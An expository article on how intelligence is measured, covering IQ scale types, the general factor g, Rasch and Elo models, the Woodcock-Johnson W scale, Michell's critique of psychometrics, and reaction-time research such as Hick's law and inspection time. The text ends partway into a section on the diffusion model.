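# Mental Chronometry and Cross-Species Scales of Intelligence

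## What an IQ score says, and what it leaves out

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that summarises how a person did on a set of mental tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles with shapes, and repeating strings of digits. Test publishers set the scale so that the average for each age group is 100 and about two people in three score between 85 and 115. The scores are useful because people with higher ones tend to do better at school and at work. But we cannot tell from the scores how much more intelligence a person at 130 has than a person at 100.

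An IQ score shows a person's position in the population. A score of 130 is in the top 2 per cent, and a score of 100 is in the middle. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, Haier (2014) rejects the idea that a person who scores 130 is 30 per cent more intelligent than one who scores 100. He was criticising studies that claimed short courses of mental training had increased intelligence because scores rose by a few points. He objected that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136, so the number of points gained does not show how much intelligence has increased. Both objections, about ratios and about differences, depend on a distinction between kinds of scale.

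### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Its members used a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stevens as their test case, and argued for seven years without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the dispute was really over the meaning of "measurement". He proposed sorting scales by which changes to their numbers leave them equally useful.

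An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it ranks. On the Mohs scale of hardness, for example, a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. Replacing the numbers 1 to 10 with their squares would lose no information, because the order would stay the same. The same is true of any replacement x′ = f(x), as long as f always increases.

On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. The only permitted changes are x′ = ax + b with a > 0, which stretch or compress the scale and shift it. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way (F = 1.8C + 32). Warming from 20 to 30 °C is half the increase of warming from 100 to 120 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two increases are 18 and 36 degrees, still one to two. Ratios of the readings do change. The ratio of 20 to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures are 68 and 50 °F, a ratio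 of 1.36.

A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values can be converted only by multiplying them by a constant, x′ = ax, as from inches to centimetres. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so the ratio of two Kelvin readings doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero or unit. Temperatures of 10 and 20 °C are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the second is 3.5 per cent hotter than the first.

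Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, adding that testers try to approximate an interval scale. He saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. He thought that the amount of most human attributes is large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures are far above absolute zero. If that is true of intelligence, the difference between an average and a gifted person could be a small fraction of the intelligence they both have, but IQ scores don't show whether it is true.

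Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the typology to guide the design of statistical software and hold that it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens had already granted part of the point, saying that strictly one ought not to average ordinal scores, but that people who do so often get fruitful results. This dispute is about which calculations are worth doing. The claim that one person is 30 per cent more intelligent than another would still need a scale with a true zero.

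### The general factor, g

A single number can cover both vocabulary and shape puzzles because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The British psychologist Charles Spearman built a theory on this pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). As Science News' *Essence of g* recounts, he used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, and extracted one dimension that the tests shared. He named it the general factor, or g, and suspected that some kind of "mental energy" lay behind it.

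An IQ score is only an estimate of g. Haier notes that some tests reflect g more strongly than others, so two test batteries can give the same person somewhat different scores.

Statisticians extract g from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. A correlation compares people's distances from the average on each test, divided by the typical size of those distances. Adding fifty points to everyone's vocabulary score, or multiplying the scores by ten, therefore leaves every correlation unchanged. Even if everyone's score on every test doubled, g would stay the same. So g describes how people differ from one another, in units based on those differences. It can't measure an amount of ability from zero, because correlations don't preserve a test's zero point and factor analysis can't recover it.

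### IQ as a quotient of ages

The first IQ was a real quotient. The French psychologist Alfred Binet had built a test for schoolchildren in which each item belonged to an age. According to EBSCO's *Intelligence quotient (IQ)*, if most nine-year-olds passed an item, it went to the nine-year level. A child's mental age was the age whose normal performance the child had reached. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by chronological age, and in 1916 the American Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100:

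IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

A six-year-old who scores like an average nine-year-old has an IQ of 100 × 9/6, or 150.

This is a ratio scale in one respect, because ages have a true zero and nine years are one and a half times six. But the ratio is between two ages, and it becomes a ratio of intelligence only if each year of growth adds the same amount, which Stern denied anyone could know. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* he answered a critic, W. Peters, who believed that mental development slows as children grow. Stern thought this belief no better founded than the belief that development runs at a steady pace. Children at each age do old tasks better but also begin to do new ones, such as handling abstract concepts, and he knew of no common measure for the two kinds of progress. He wrote that it was meaningless to ask whether the step from ten to eleven is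 psychologically larger than the step from six to seven, and he called drawing the steps as equal "merely a methodical device".

Stern conceded a sharper point from Peters, that the average IQ is 100 at every age only because testers make it so. They move items from one age level to another until the average child's mental age matches the child's actual age, so the constant average is not a finding about children. Whether an individual child's IQ stays the same can be tested, however, and Stern could cite American results. On retesting, about half of the scores changed by more than five points, and about one in twenty changed by 15 or more. A child's standing relative to other children was therefore fairly stable, even though nobody could measure how far apart the children were in intelligence.

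The quotient also does not work for adults, because mental growth levels off while age keeps rising. Stern noted that the IQ already falls as mental growth nears its end. If a person's mental age stops rising at 16, the formula gives an IQ of 100 at age 16 and 50 at age 32, even though the person has lost no ability.

### From rank to bell curve

Present-day tests drop the quotient and keep the name. A deviation IQ compares a person only with others of the same age, and the usual way to compute it has four steps. The tester counts the correct answers, which gives a raw score. The tester then finds what share p of the age group scored lower. Next comes the bell curve, or normal distribution: the tester looks up how many standard deviations above or below the mean a person with that share below would stand if scores followed the curve exactly. (The standard deviation is a measure of the typical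 spread around the average.) Finally the tester multiplies by 15 and adds 100:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ stands for the look-up in the third step. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* describes a simulation that follows these steps with 24 million artificial people. They took a 31-item test, and the researchers ranked them within 2,190 age groups of about 11,000 each, then converted the ranks to IQs.

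An invented example shows how the conversion affects the distances between scores. Three people of the same age take two tests, and the second test has many items that only the most able people solve.

| Person | Correct on first test | Correct on second test | Share of age group below | IQ on either test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| Ben | 21 | 12 | 84% | 115 |
| Carl | 23 | 20 | 98% | 130 |

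Ben's raw score is much closer to Carl's on the first test and much closer to Ann's on the second. Their IQs are the same on both tests, with Ben's exactly halfway between the other two, because the formula uses only the ranks of the scores. Squaring the raw scores or taking their logarithms wouldn't change anyone's IQ either.

The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore not evidence of how intelligence is distributed. The scoring would produce the same curve if ability in the population fell into two clusters or had a long tail of geniuses. The scoring also sets the equal intervals. Gregory Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by stipulation.

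Some tests skip the ranking and rescale the raw scores to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for test developers, distinguishes this linear method, which keeps the shape of the raw score distribution, from methods that impose a shape. No transformation can raise the level of measurement, so the rescaled scores form an interval scale only if the number of correct answers already did. The example of Ann, Ben and Carl gives some reason to doubt that it did, because the number correct depends on which items the tester included. *The GRoNC* therefore treats such scores as ordinal unless the developer can justify a stronger claim, for example by showing that the answers fit an item response model, a formula that links each answer to the person's ability and the item's difficulty.

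The ordinal reading matters in practice. American schools often diagnose learning disabilities by looking for gaps among a child's IQ and achievement scores, which assumes that the sizes of those gaps are meaningful. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, examined the most common method of this type and judged it unsound, partly because it requires test scores to have properties they lack.

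### Why 160 is not 1.6 times 100

A person with an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. Testers chose to set the mean at 100 points and the standard deviation at 15. Calling this person 1.6 times as intelligent as the average is an error that comes from reading those 15 points as 15 per cent of something.

Other conventions are in daily use, and Timmerman and colleagues list several. Each gives a different ratio between the same person and the average. T-scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the person would score 90 and seem 1.8 times as intelligent as the average. The separate parts of the Wechsler tests are scored with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so the person would score 22 and seem 2.2 times as intelligent. Statisticians commonly set the mean at zero, which would make the person infinitely more intelligent than the average and give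 everyone below the average a negative amount of intelligence.

An IQ of 160 represented a ratio of 1.6 only under the old quotient, which gave that score to a ten-year-old who performed like an average sixteen-year-old. Even then, that ratio compared ages rather than amounts of intelligence.

An IQ score near 160 is partly a guess, even as a rank, because the samples used to set norms rarely include anyone who scores that high. If scores follow the bell curve, about one person in 44 reaches 130, but only about one in 32,000 reaches 160. Timmerman and colleagues report that 400 people per age group is a good sample for setting norms. A tester would need about eighty samples of that size to expect one person to reach 160, so testers assign such scores by extending the curve beyond the people they tested.

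### Two steps from a number to intelligence

Lewis divides the task of building a better scale into two steps. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to what people care about. Suppose one pupil gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test and another gets four. The first step is to work out what these marks imply about the pupils' ability to answer such questions in general. The second is to work out what that ability implies about how good they are at mathematics.

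Marks support claims about order much more easily than claims about amounts. If marks correlate with the ability, and the ability with mathematical talent, the pupil with six marks is probably the better mathematician. But to support the claim that this pupil is 50 per cent better, both relationships would have to be close to laws of nature, not just loose correlations.

Both links hold for sprinting. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because timing a run over a known distance gives speed, and speed is what people mean by being fast. When footballers are judged by their running speed, only the first link holds. A stopwatch measures a player's speed as well as it measures a sprinter's, but a player who runs 10 per cent faster is not a 10 per cent better footballer. With a test of ball control, even the first link is in doubt, since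 nobody knows whether equal gains in the test score are equal gains in control.

IQ has difficulties both in measuring performance and in relating that measurement to intelligence. The scoring either reduces performance to a rank or relies on a count that depends on the choice of items, so it yields no trustworthy amounts. Even if some method did yield them, they would be amounts of skill at answering test questions, which would still have to be linked to intelligence. Reaction times are measured in milliseconds, which have a true zero, so nearly all the difficulty is in the step from speed to intelligence.

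Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers filled with them mark different temperature intervals as equal. Lewis recalls that physicists overcame this only by slowly correcting theory and instruments against each other. There is no theory of intelligence that could be used this way. In 2014, Haier found that no ratio scale of intelligence existed, and suspected that creating one might require redefining intelligence in terms of the brain or how it processes information.

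## From test scores to an underlying ability

A raw test score depends on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response models are designed to separate the two. They assign each person an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, and estimate both from which questions each person answered correctly. If this works, the estimated difference in ability between two people no longer depends on which test they took.

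### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. In it, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The constant e is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises towards 100 per cent as ability rises further above the difficulty.

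The formula is easier to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is measured in logits and has no upper or lower limit. In the Rasch model, it equals ability minus difficulty. Testers usually place the zero at the median difficulty of the items, as *Assessing Learning in Small Sized Physics Courses* (2015) explains, so an ability of zero doesn't mean having no ability.

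Suppose Dana has an ability of 2 logits and Finn has an ability of 1, and both try an easy item and a hard one.

| | Easy item (difficulty 0) | Hard item (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (ability 2) | 88%, odds 7.39 | 50%, odds 1 |
| Finn (ability 1) | 73%, odds 2.72 | 27%, odds 0.37 |

Dana leads Finn by 15 percentage points on the easy item and by 23 on the hard one, but her odds are 2.72 times Finn's on both. One logit of ability multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72) on every item, whatever its difficulty.

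This makes it possible to compare two people without knowing how hard the items were. If Dana and Finn both attempt a long list of items, the model predicts that, among the items exactly one of them solved, Dana will have solved about 2.72 for every one that Finn solved. The difficulties cancel out of the ratio, so an easy list and a hard list should give the same result. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. In practice, it lets a tester estimate a student's ability from any selection of items in a calibrated pool.

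The property holds only for items that fit the model, and many do not. Users of the Rasch model tend to treat a misfit as a fault in the item. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes the development of a student survey, says the aim is to build an instrument that meets the requirements of specific objectivity, rather than to find a formula that fits the students' answers. The equal units of such an instrument are real, but they depend partly on which items its builders kept.

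### The same formula in chess

Chess ratings rest on the same arithmetic. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In its common form the formula is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) equates the Elo formula for expected results with the Rasch formula. The opponent's rating replaces the item's difficulty, and only the base and the size of the unit differ. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one logit is about 174 points. After a game, each rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and expected results. If K is 20, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 10 points. Some educational software rates pupils against questions in the same way.

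Ratings have an arbitrary zero, but they can be converted to a ratio scale. Raising 10 to the power of rating/400, or e to the power of ability, gives a quantity often called strength. Lewis explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that strength has a true zero, at which a player loses to everyone, and that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. Dana's strength is 7.39 and Finn's is 2.72.

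Test answers can therefore give a ratio scale. For the two pupils who scored six and four out of ten in maths, the odds of answering correctly are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, a ratio of 2.25. This is more plausibly a ratio of some underlying quantity than the 1.5 between their marks, since it should hold on other items that fit the model. But it compares how good the pupils are at answering maths questions, and Lewis's second step, from that skill to mathematical talent, is as uncertain as before. The problem is much smaller for chess, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess.

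### The W scale

Richard Woodcock, an American test author, built a widely used battery on the Rasch model. Woodcock (1998), in *Rasch and the Woodcock Tests*, dates his use of the model for calibrating items to 1970. The Woodcock-Johnson tests cover both cognitive abilities and school subjects, and they report ability on the W scale, which is the Rasch scale with more convenient numbers:

W = 500 + (20 / ln 9) × ability in logits

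One logit is therefore about 9.1 points. The scale's centre, 500, is the level at age ten, according to *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*. Items and people share the scale, so a person's W minus an item's W predicts the chance of a correct answer. The odd-looking multiplier gives round percentages. *Relative Proficiency* shows that a person answers correctly 10 per cent of the time when 20 points below the item, 25 per cent when 10 below, 50 per cent when equal to it, 75 per cent when 10 above and 90 per cent when 20 above.

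A W score can rise as a child learns, whereas an IQ stays at 100 for a child who keeps pace with others of the same age. The W scale also lets a psychologist express a difference in ability as a difference in success on tasks. Riverside Insights' *Describing Abilities Using the Relative Proficiency Index (RPI)* gives the example of a child with an index of 50/90 in reading comprehension, who would succeed on half of the tasks that typical children of the same age or grade do with 90 per cent success. This child is 20 points behind them on the W scale.

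The same calculation gives stranger results for gifted people. Someone who scores 550, among peers who average 500, has a 99.95 per cent chance of success on items that the peers answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. The gap looks small in these percentages, so *Relative Proficiency* reverses the comparison. On items that the gifted person answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, the typical peer succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time. In both comparisons, the gifted person's odds of success are 243 times the peer's. This ratio is legitimate, and it is a good example of why a ratio of odds should not be read as a ratio of intelligence.

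*WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) reports norms for the current edition from 5,837 people aged 3 to over 90. A separate study of 1,430 people provided data to calibrate second versions of the untimed tests. For the previous edition, *Assessment Service Bulletin Number I* describes how the items of each untimed achievement test were placed on a common scale of difficulty before items were chosen for each of three parallel forms.

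*Specificity, Co-Occurrence, and Growth* uses W scores to follow reading and maths in children with learning disabilities, on the grounds that they form an equal-interval scale comparable across ages and tests. This is true of log-odds if the items fit the model. A gain of 10 points triples the odds of success in both spelling and calculation, but the model does not imply that the two gains are equal amounts of learning.

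### What a slope parameter costs

Some items separate people more sharply than others. On a sharp item, nearly everyone below a certain level fails and nearly everyone above it succeeds, while on a blunt one the chance of success rises slowly with ability. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a slope as well as a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

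Suppose Dana and Finn try two items that both have a difficulty of 1.5, halfway between their abilities. On the item with a slope of 0.5, Dana has a 56 per cent chance of answering correctly and Finn has a 44 per cent chance, so her odds are 1.65 times his. On the item with a slope of 2, the chances are 73 and 27 per cent, and her odds are 7.39 times his. They are still one unit apart in ability, but that unit no longer multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item.

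The items also no longer have a single order of difficulty, because the blunt item is easier for people with abilities below 1.5 and the sharp item is easier for people above 1.5.

Most users of item response models accept this drawback because real items differ in slope. Epoch AI, for example, includes a slope in its Capabilities Index, which scores AI models. The alternative is to discard items until the remaining ones have about the same slope, which restores the Rasch units for a narrower set of questions.

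### How the curve sets the intervals

Both models use the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to turn the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. Such a function is called a link function. Other link functions include one based on the bell curve and lopsided ones such as the complementary log-log function. The table shows where each would place people on the ability scale, based on their chance of success on a single item. In every column, the step from 50 to 75 per cent is one unit.

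| Chance of success | Logistic | Bell curve | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The three columns put the people in the same order but space them differently. On the logistic scale, the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent is about twice as large as the step from 50 to 75 per cent, while on the scale in the last column it is only about 0.6 times as large. The logistic and the bell curve hardly differ between 10 and 90 per cent, so the choice between them matters most for people whose ability is far from the difficulty of the items.

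Evidence can sometimes settle the choice of curve. According to *Simulating Ability* (2013), Elo's first model used the bell curve and the World Chess Federation still did, but the United States Chess Federation switched to the logistic curve after finding that it fit real results better. Chess federations can check this because they have results from games between players with ability gaps of many sizes, but the check assumes that one curve fits all pairs of players. If each test item can have its own curve, as long as the chance of success never falls as ability rises, the result is something like Mokken scaling, which Lewis describes as leaving only order.

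Even if the logistic model fit perfectly, we couldn't tell from test results whether to measure ability in logits or as strength, the exponential of that value, because both scales predict exactly the same answers to every question. A child who gains one logit a year improves at a steady pace on the logit scale, but the same child's strength multiplies by 2.72 every year, so growth on the strength scale accelerates without end.

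### Joining tests for different ages

No single set of questions suits both a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old. To follow growth over a longer period, testers give neighbouring age groups some of the same questions and use these to join the separate scales into one. This method, called vertical scaling, can change how fast growth appears to be.

Suppose children's reading ability grows by one unit a year from age 6 to age 12. Until they are nine, they take a booklet whose items have a slope of 1, and after that they take one whose items have a slope of 1.5. If a tester fits the Rasch model to each booklet and aligns the two scales at age nine, the children appear to gain one logit a year before nine and 1.5 logits a year afterwards, so their progress seems to speed up when they change booklets. If the slopes were reversed, it would seem to slow down.

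The two-parameter model can correct for this by stretching the scales to match, but only if every item's curve has the same basic shape and the shared items work the same way for older and younger children. The later booklet may also test different skills, such as drawing inferences where the earlier one tested recognising words. Stern's difficulty with the years of childhood recurs here, because there is no common measure for getting better at old tasks and beginning new ones. Lewis notes that, depending on the method, children's growth can seem to explode or shrink as they go through school, with little evidence to show which picture is right. The W scale runs from early childhood to old age, so its intervals are most secure between people who could reasonably take the same items.

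### Michell's objection

All of these models assume that ability is a quantity. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists have not justified this assumption. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he distinguished the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute has the structure of a quantity from the instrumental task of devising a way to measure it. He argued that psychologists had started on the instrumental task without doing the scientific one. He partly blamed Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, since almost any scoring procedure meets that definition. In a 2000 paper, he called psychometrics a pathological science because it had failed to test its central hypothesis and had concealed that failure.

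We can show that length is a quantity by laying rods end to end, but we cannot combine two people's abilities this way. In *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), the American mathematicians Duncan Luce and John Tukey provided another method. If two factors jointly produce an outcome, we can tell from the order of the outcomes whether the factors add up like quantities. For a test, the factors are people's ability and the items' easiness, and the outcome is the share of correct answers.

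The first requirement is a consistent order of groups and items. If one group does better than another on one item, it must not do worse on a different item, and if one item is easier than another for one group, it must not be harder for a different group. Items with crossing curves, like the blunt and sharp ones above, fail this requirement. Comparisons between species must meet a similar requirement, measurement invariance, before they can use the same test.

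The next requirement, double cancellation, is more demanding. The invented results below have a consistent order and still fail it.

| | Hard item | Middle item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Middle group | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Strong group | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The weak group does better on the middle item (30 per cent) than the middle group does on the hard one (20). If ability and easiness add, the hard and middle items must therefore differ more in easiness than the weak and middle groups differ in ability. The middle group also does better on the easy item (80) than the strong group does on the middle one (70), so the middle and easy items must differ more than the middle and strong groups do. Together, these results imply that the hard and easy items differ more than the weak and strong groups do. The weak group should then do better on the easy item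 than the strong group does on the hard one, but it scores 40 per cent against the strong group's 50.

Changing the link function cannot repair this, because the argument uses only the order of the percentages. If a set of results passes and meets some technical conditions about how finely people and items vary, Luce and Tukey's theorem gives interval scales for both ability and easiness. Results that followed the Rasch model exactly would pass, since their log-odds equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Supporters of the model have therefore presented it as a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. But real percentages contain sampling error, so a true violation can be hard to tell from noise in small samples.

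The Dutch psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. An item response model assumes, among other things, that ability is a quantity, and its predictions about test answers can fail. Psychometricians who check the fit of such models are therefore testing that assumption along with the others.

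Michell replied that the Rasch model's interval scale depends on chance. If a tester improved the items until luck and lapses of attention played no part, each person would solve every item below a certain difficulty and fail every item above it. The results would show who is ahead of whom, but not by how much, because in the Rasch model all the information about distance comes from cases where a weaker person succeeds or a stronger one fails. Making the items perfectly discriminating would therefore destroy the interval scale, which is paradoxical if the scale was measuring ability.

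One answer is that chance is part of some abilities. Nobody treats upsets in chess as errors, and a small gap in strength partly means that upsets are common. On this view, though, the unit depends on the task as well as on the people. Lewis points out that the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football, so the same gap in skill could produce different odds in the two games. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that data can count against a quantitative model, but a good fit doesn't single out one scale of ability, because logits and strength fit equally well. The size of the unit also still depends on how much luck the items allow.

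### One capacity or several

A test could have equal units and still measure a mixture of things. Whether its scale measures intelligence depends partly on whether a single capacity causes people's scores.

The word "capacity" has also caused confusion. In *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler (1935), who later designed the tests that carry his name, devoted a chapter to its meaning. He began with capacity as volume, as in the capacity of a skull, and concluded that in psychology the word had for practical purposes come to mean the same as "ability". In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, Turkheimer objects that a capacity is a maximum. The capacity of a car's boot is how much it could hold, however many suitcases are in it today. He largely agrees that IQ tests measure what a person can do now, but thinks that calling this a capacity encourages people to read a score as a limit on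 what the person could ever do. He was still looking for a good example of a tester identifying someone who functioned poorly but had the potential to do much better.

In the dispute about g, "capacity" needs a narrower meaning: whatever property of a mind or brain causes test performance. A general factor extracted from correlations is not necessarily a capacity in this sense. LaForte and colleagues specify that the g in their battery is "psychometric g" and not a biological g in the brain.

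Their general score combines eight tests with equal weights, because they found that varying the weights by age made almost no difference. The choice of tests, however, does affect the score. They dropped auditory processing, partly because users reported that it lowered the scores of people who were weak in that one area. They also replaced a number-series test with a shape puzzle, because the old test may have distorted the scores of people with poor mathematics skills. Both changes are sensible, but they alter some people's general scores even if their abilities stay the same.

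The oldest view, Spearman's, is that g is a single cause that affects every test. Each test is then like an imperfect thermometer, and scores from different tests should be convertible into one another once each test's distortions are known. This is the most favourable case for a common scale. If researchers found the cause in the brain, they might even be able to measure it in a physical unit with a true zero.

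Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that no such cause is needed. In their theory, mutualism, the mind starts with many separate processes that help one another to develop. A good memory helps a child to learn words, for instance, and knowing more words makes new material easier to remember. In a version with two processes, x₁ and x₂, each process ends up at a level set by its own resources K plus a share m of the other's level:

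x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

With m at 0.5 and both resources at 10, both processes reach 20. If a child's first resource is 14 instead, the first process reaches 25.3 and the second reaches 22.7, even though the second resource is still 10. Across many children, the two levels will correlate even if the resources do not, and factor analysis will find a general factor. That factor summarises how far the whole system has developed. An amount of g is a weighted average of the process levels, so its size depends on the weights, and two children can have the same amount with different levels of each process.

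In 2016, Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed a different account, called process overlap theory. They argued that every test item draws on several processes, some specific to its subject and some general, such as holding attention on a goal. Tests correlate because they share general processes. Strength elsewhere can't make up for a weakness in a general process, so the chance of success on an item behaves like a product rather than a sum.

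Suppose a person must get through both an attention part and a vocabulary part to solve an item. Someone with a 90 per cent chance on the attention part and a 50 per cent chance on the vocabulary part solves it 45 per cent of the time. If learning more words raises the vocabulary chance to 90 per cent, the total rises to 81 per cent and the odds multiply by 5.2. For someone with only a 30 per cent chance on the attention part, the same improvement raises the total from 15 to 27 per cent and multiplies the odds by 2.1. The benefit of learning words therefore depends on attention, which violates the Rasch model's rule that one step of ability multiplies the odds equally on every item. If items work this way, separate scales for attention and vocabulary might still be possible, but a single ability number could not represent both.

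Positive correlations among tests can't distinguish the three theories, since all three predict them. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* shows how the same scores support both kinds of description. It removed the effect of age from W scores on the Woodcock-Johnson tests, then calculated how central each test was in a network of direct links and how strongly it reflected g. Distinguishing the theories requires other evidence, such as whether training one process improves the others, or whether a simpler measurement taken closer to the brain predicts performance on all the tests.

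## How mental speed is measured and how it relates to IQ

Mental chronometry is the study of mental processes through the time they take. Its oldest simple measure that might predict performance on every kind of mental test is reaction time, the time from when a stimulus, such as a light, appears to when the response starts. In the late nineteenth century Francis Galton measured the reaction times of thousands of Londoners because he expected more intelligent people to react faster. On average they do, but the relationship is weak, and psychologists still disagree about whether mental speed explains it.

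### Donders's subtraction

In a simple reaction task, a person presses a button as soon as anything appears. In a choice reaction task, several things can appear, each with its own button. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders found in 1868 that choosing takes longer, and subtracted the simple time from the choice time. Both tasks require seeing the stimulus and moving a finger, so the difference should be the time needed to tell the stimuli apart and select a response.

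*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports reaction times for 714 people from the Glasgow area who were about 30 years old. They averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple task and 539 on a task with four possible digits. Donders's method subtracts the first time from the second, which gives 249 milliseconds for the extra mental work.

The subtraction assumes that adding a choice leaves the rest of the task unchanged, and later experiments showed this is often false. In the Glasgow tasks, for example, people used one finger for the simple task and four for the choice task. A safer design changes the amount of one mental operation instead of adding a new one. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether another digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to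 the response time, which he took to be the time needed to check one more item in memory.

### Hick's law

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick varied the number of possible stimuli. He found that reaction time rises by a constant amount each time the number of choices doubles:

RT = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely choices, and log₂(n) is the number of times n can be halved before reaching one. Each halving is one bit, so picking one light out of eight takes three bits. The intercept, a, is the reaction time when there is only one possibility, and the slope, b, is the extra time per bit. The table applies the formula to two invented people. Gita has an intercept of 300 milliseconds and a slope of 40 milliseconds per bit, while Hal has an intercept of 330 and a slope of 25.

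| Choices | Bits | Gita | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 ms | 330 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 340 ms | 355 ms |
| 4 | 2 | 380 ms | 380 ms |
| 8 | 3 | 420 ms | 405 ms |

Gita is faster with one or two choices and Hal is faster with eight. Their slopes imply that Hal processes 40 bits a second and Gita 25. The slope attracted intelligence researchers because it seems to reflect only how fast a person processes information, while the time taken by the eyes and fingers is included in the intercept. According to Der and Deary, the prediction that IQ would correlate with the slope but not the intercept goes back to Hick.

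### The Jensen box and the odd-man-out task

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen built an apparatus to test this prediction. The Jensen box has a "home" button surrounded by a semicircle of eight other buttons, each with a small light. The person holds down the home button, hears a warning tone, and waits for a light. When one comes on, they lift their finger and press the button beside it. The time from the light to the lift is the decision time, and the time from the lift to the press is the movement time. By using one, two, four or eight of the lights, the experimenter can also estimate the person's slope.

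The two times can't be fully separated, because people can lift the finger first and finish deciding while it is moving. Masking the light removes the advantage of lifting early. Der and Deary used a different device, on which the fingers rest on the response buttons throughout, so no movement comes before the press.

In the odd-man-out task, three lights on the Jensen box come on together and the person presses the one farthest from the other two. If lights 1, 2 and 7 come on, the answer is easy to see: 7. If lights 1, 5 and 8 come on, the answer is 1, but the person has to compare a gap of four with a gap of three. Reaction times on this task correlate with IQ at about 0.3 to 0.6 in size, which is typically higher than for other reaction-time tasks. Frearson and Eysenck, who introduced the task in 1986, found that reaction times correlated no more strongly with IQ when the gaps were closer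 in size than when the displays were easy. In 1994, Diascro and Brody found a stronger correlation using a version with more distances to compare. The number of comparisons may therefore matter more than how fine each comparison is.

### Inspection time

Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which a person reliably makes a simple visual judgement. In the usual procedure, two vertical lines of clearly different lengths flash on a screen. A mask, such as a pair of thicker lines, then covers them so that the person can't keep examining the image lingering in their visual system. The person says which line was longer, taking as long as they like. The experimenter varies the exposure to find the shortest one at which the person reaches a set accuracy, such as 85 per cent.

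Inspection time tasks don't time the response, so responding quickly doesn't help and caution isn't penalised. A lapse of attention can still spoil a trial, since the lines may be visible for only a few hundredths of a second. *Reaction time and intelligence from age 56 to 69 years* describes inspection time and reaction time as more basic measures of speed than the timed coding exercises in IQ batteries, and reports that all three are associated with intelligence in normal adults.

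### Separating speed from caution

A person can react slowly because they take in information slowly or because they want to be surer before they answer. The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978, separates these causes by using errors as well as response times. It applies to decisions with two options, such as whether a square contains more orange or more blue dots.

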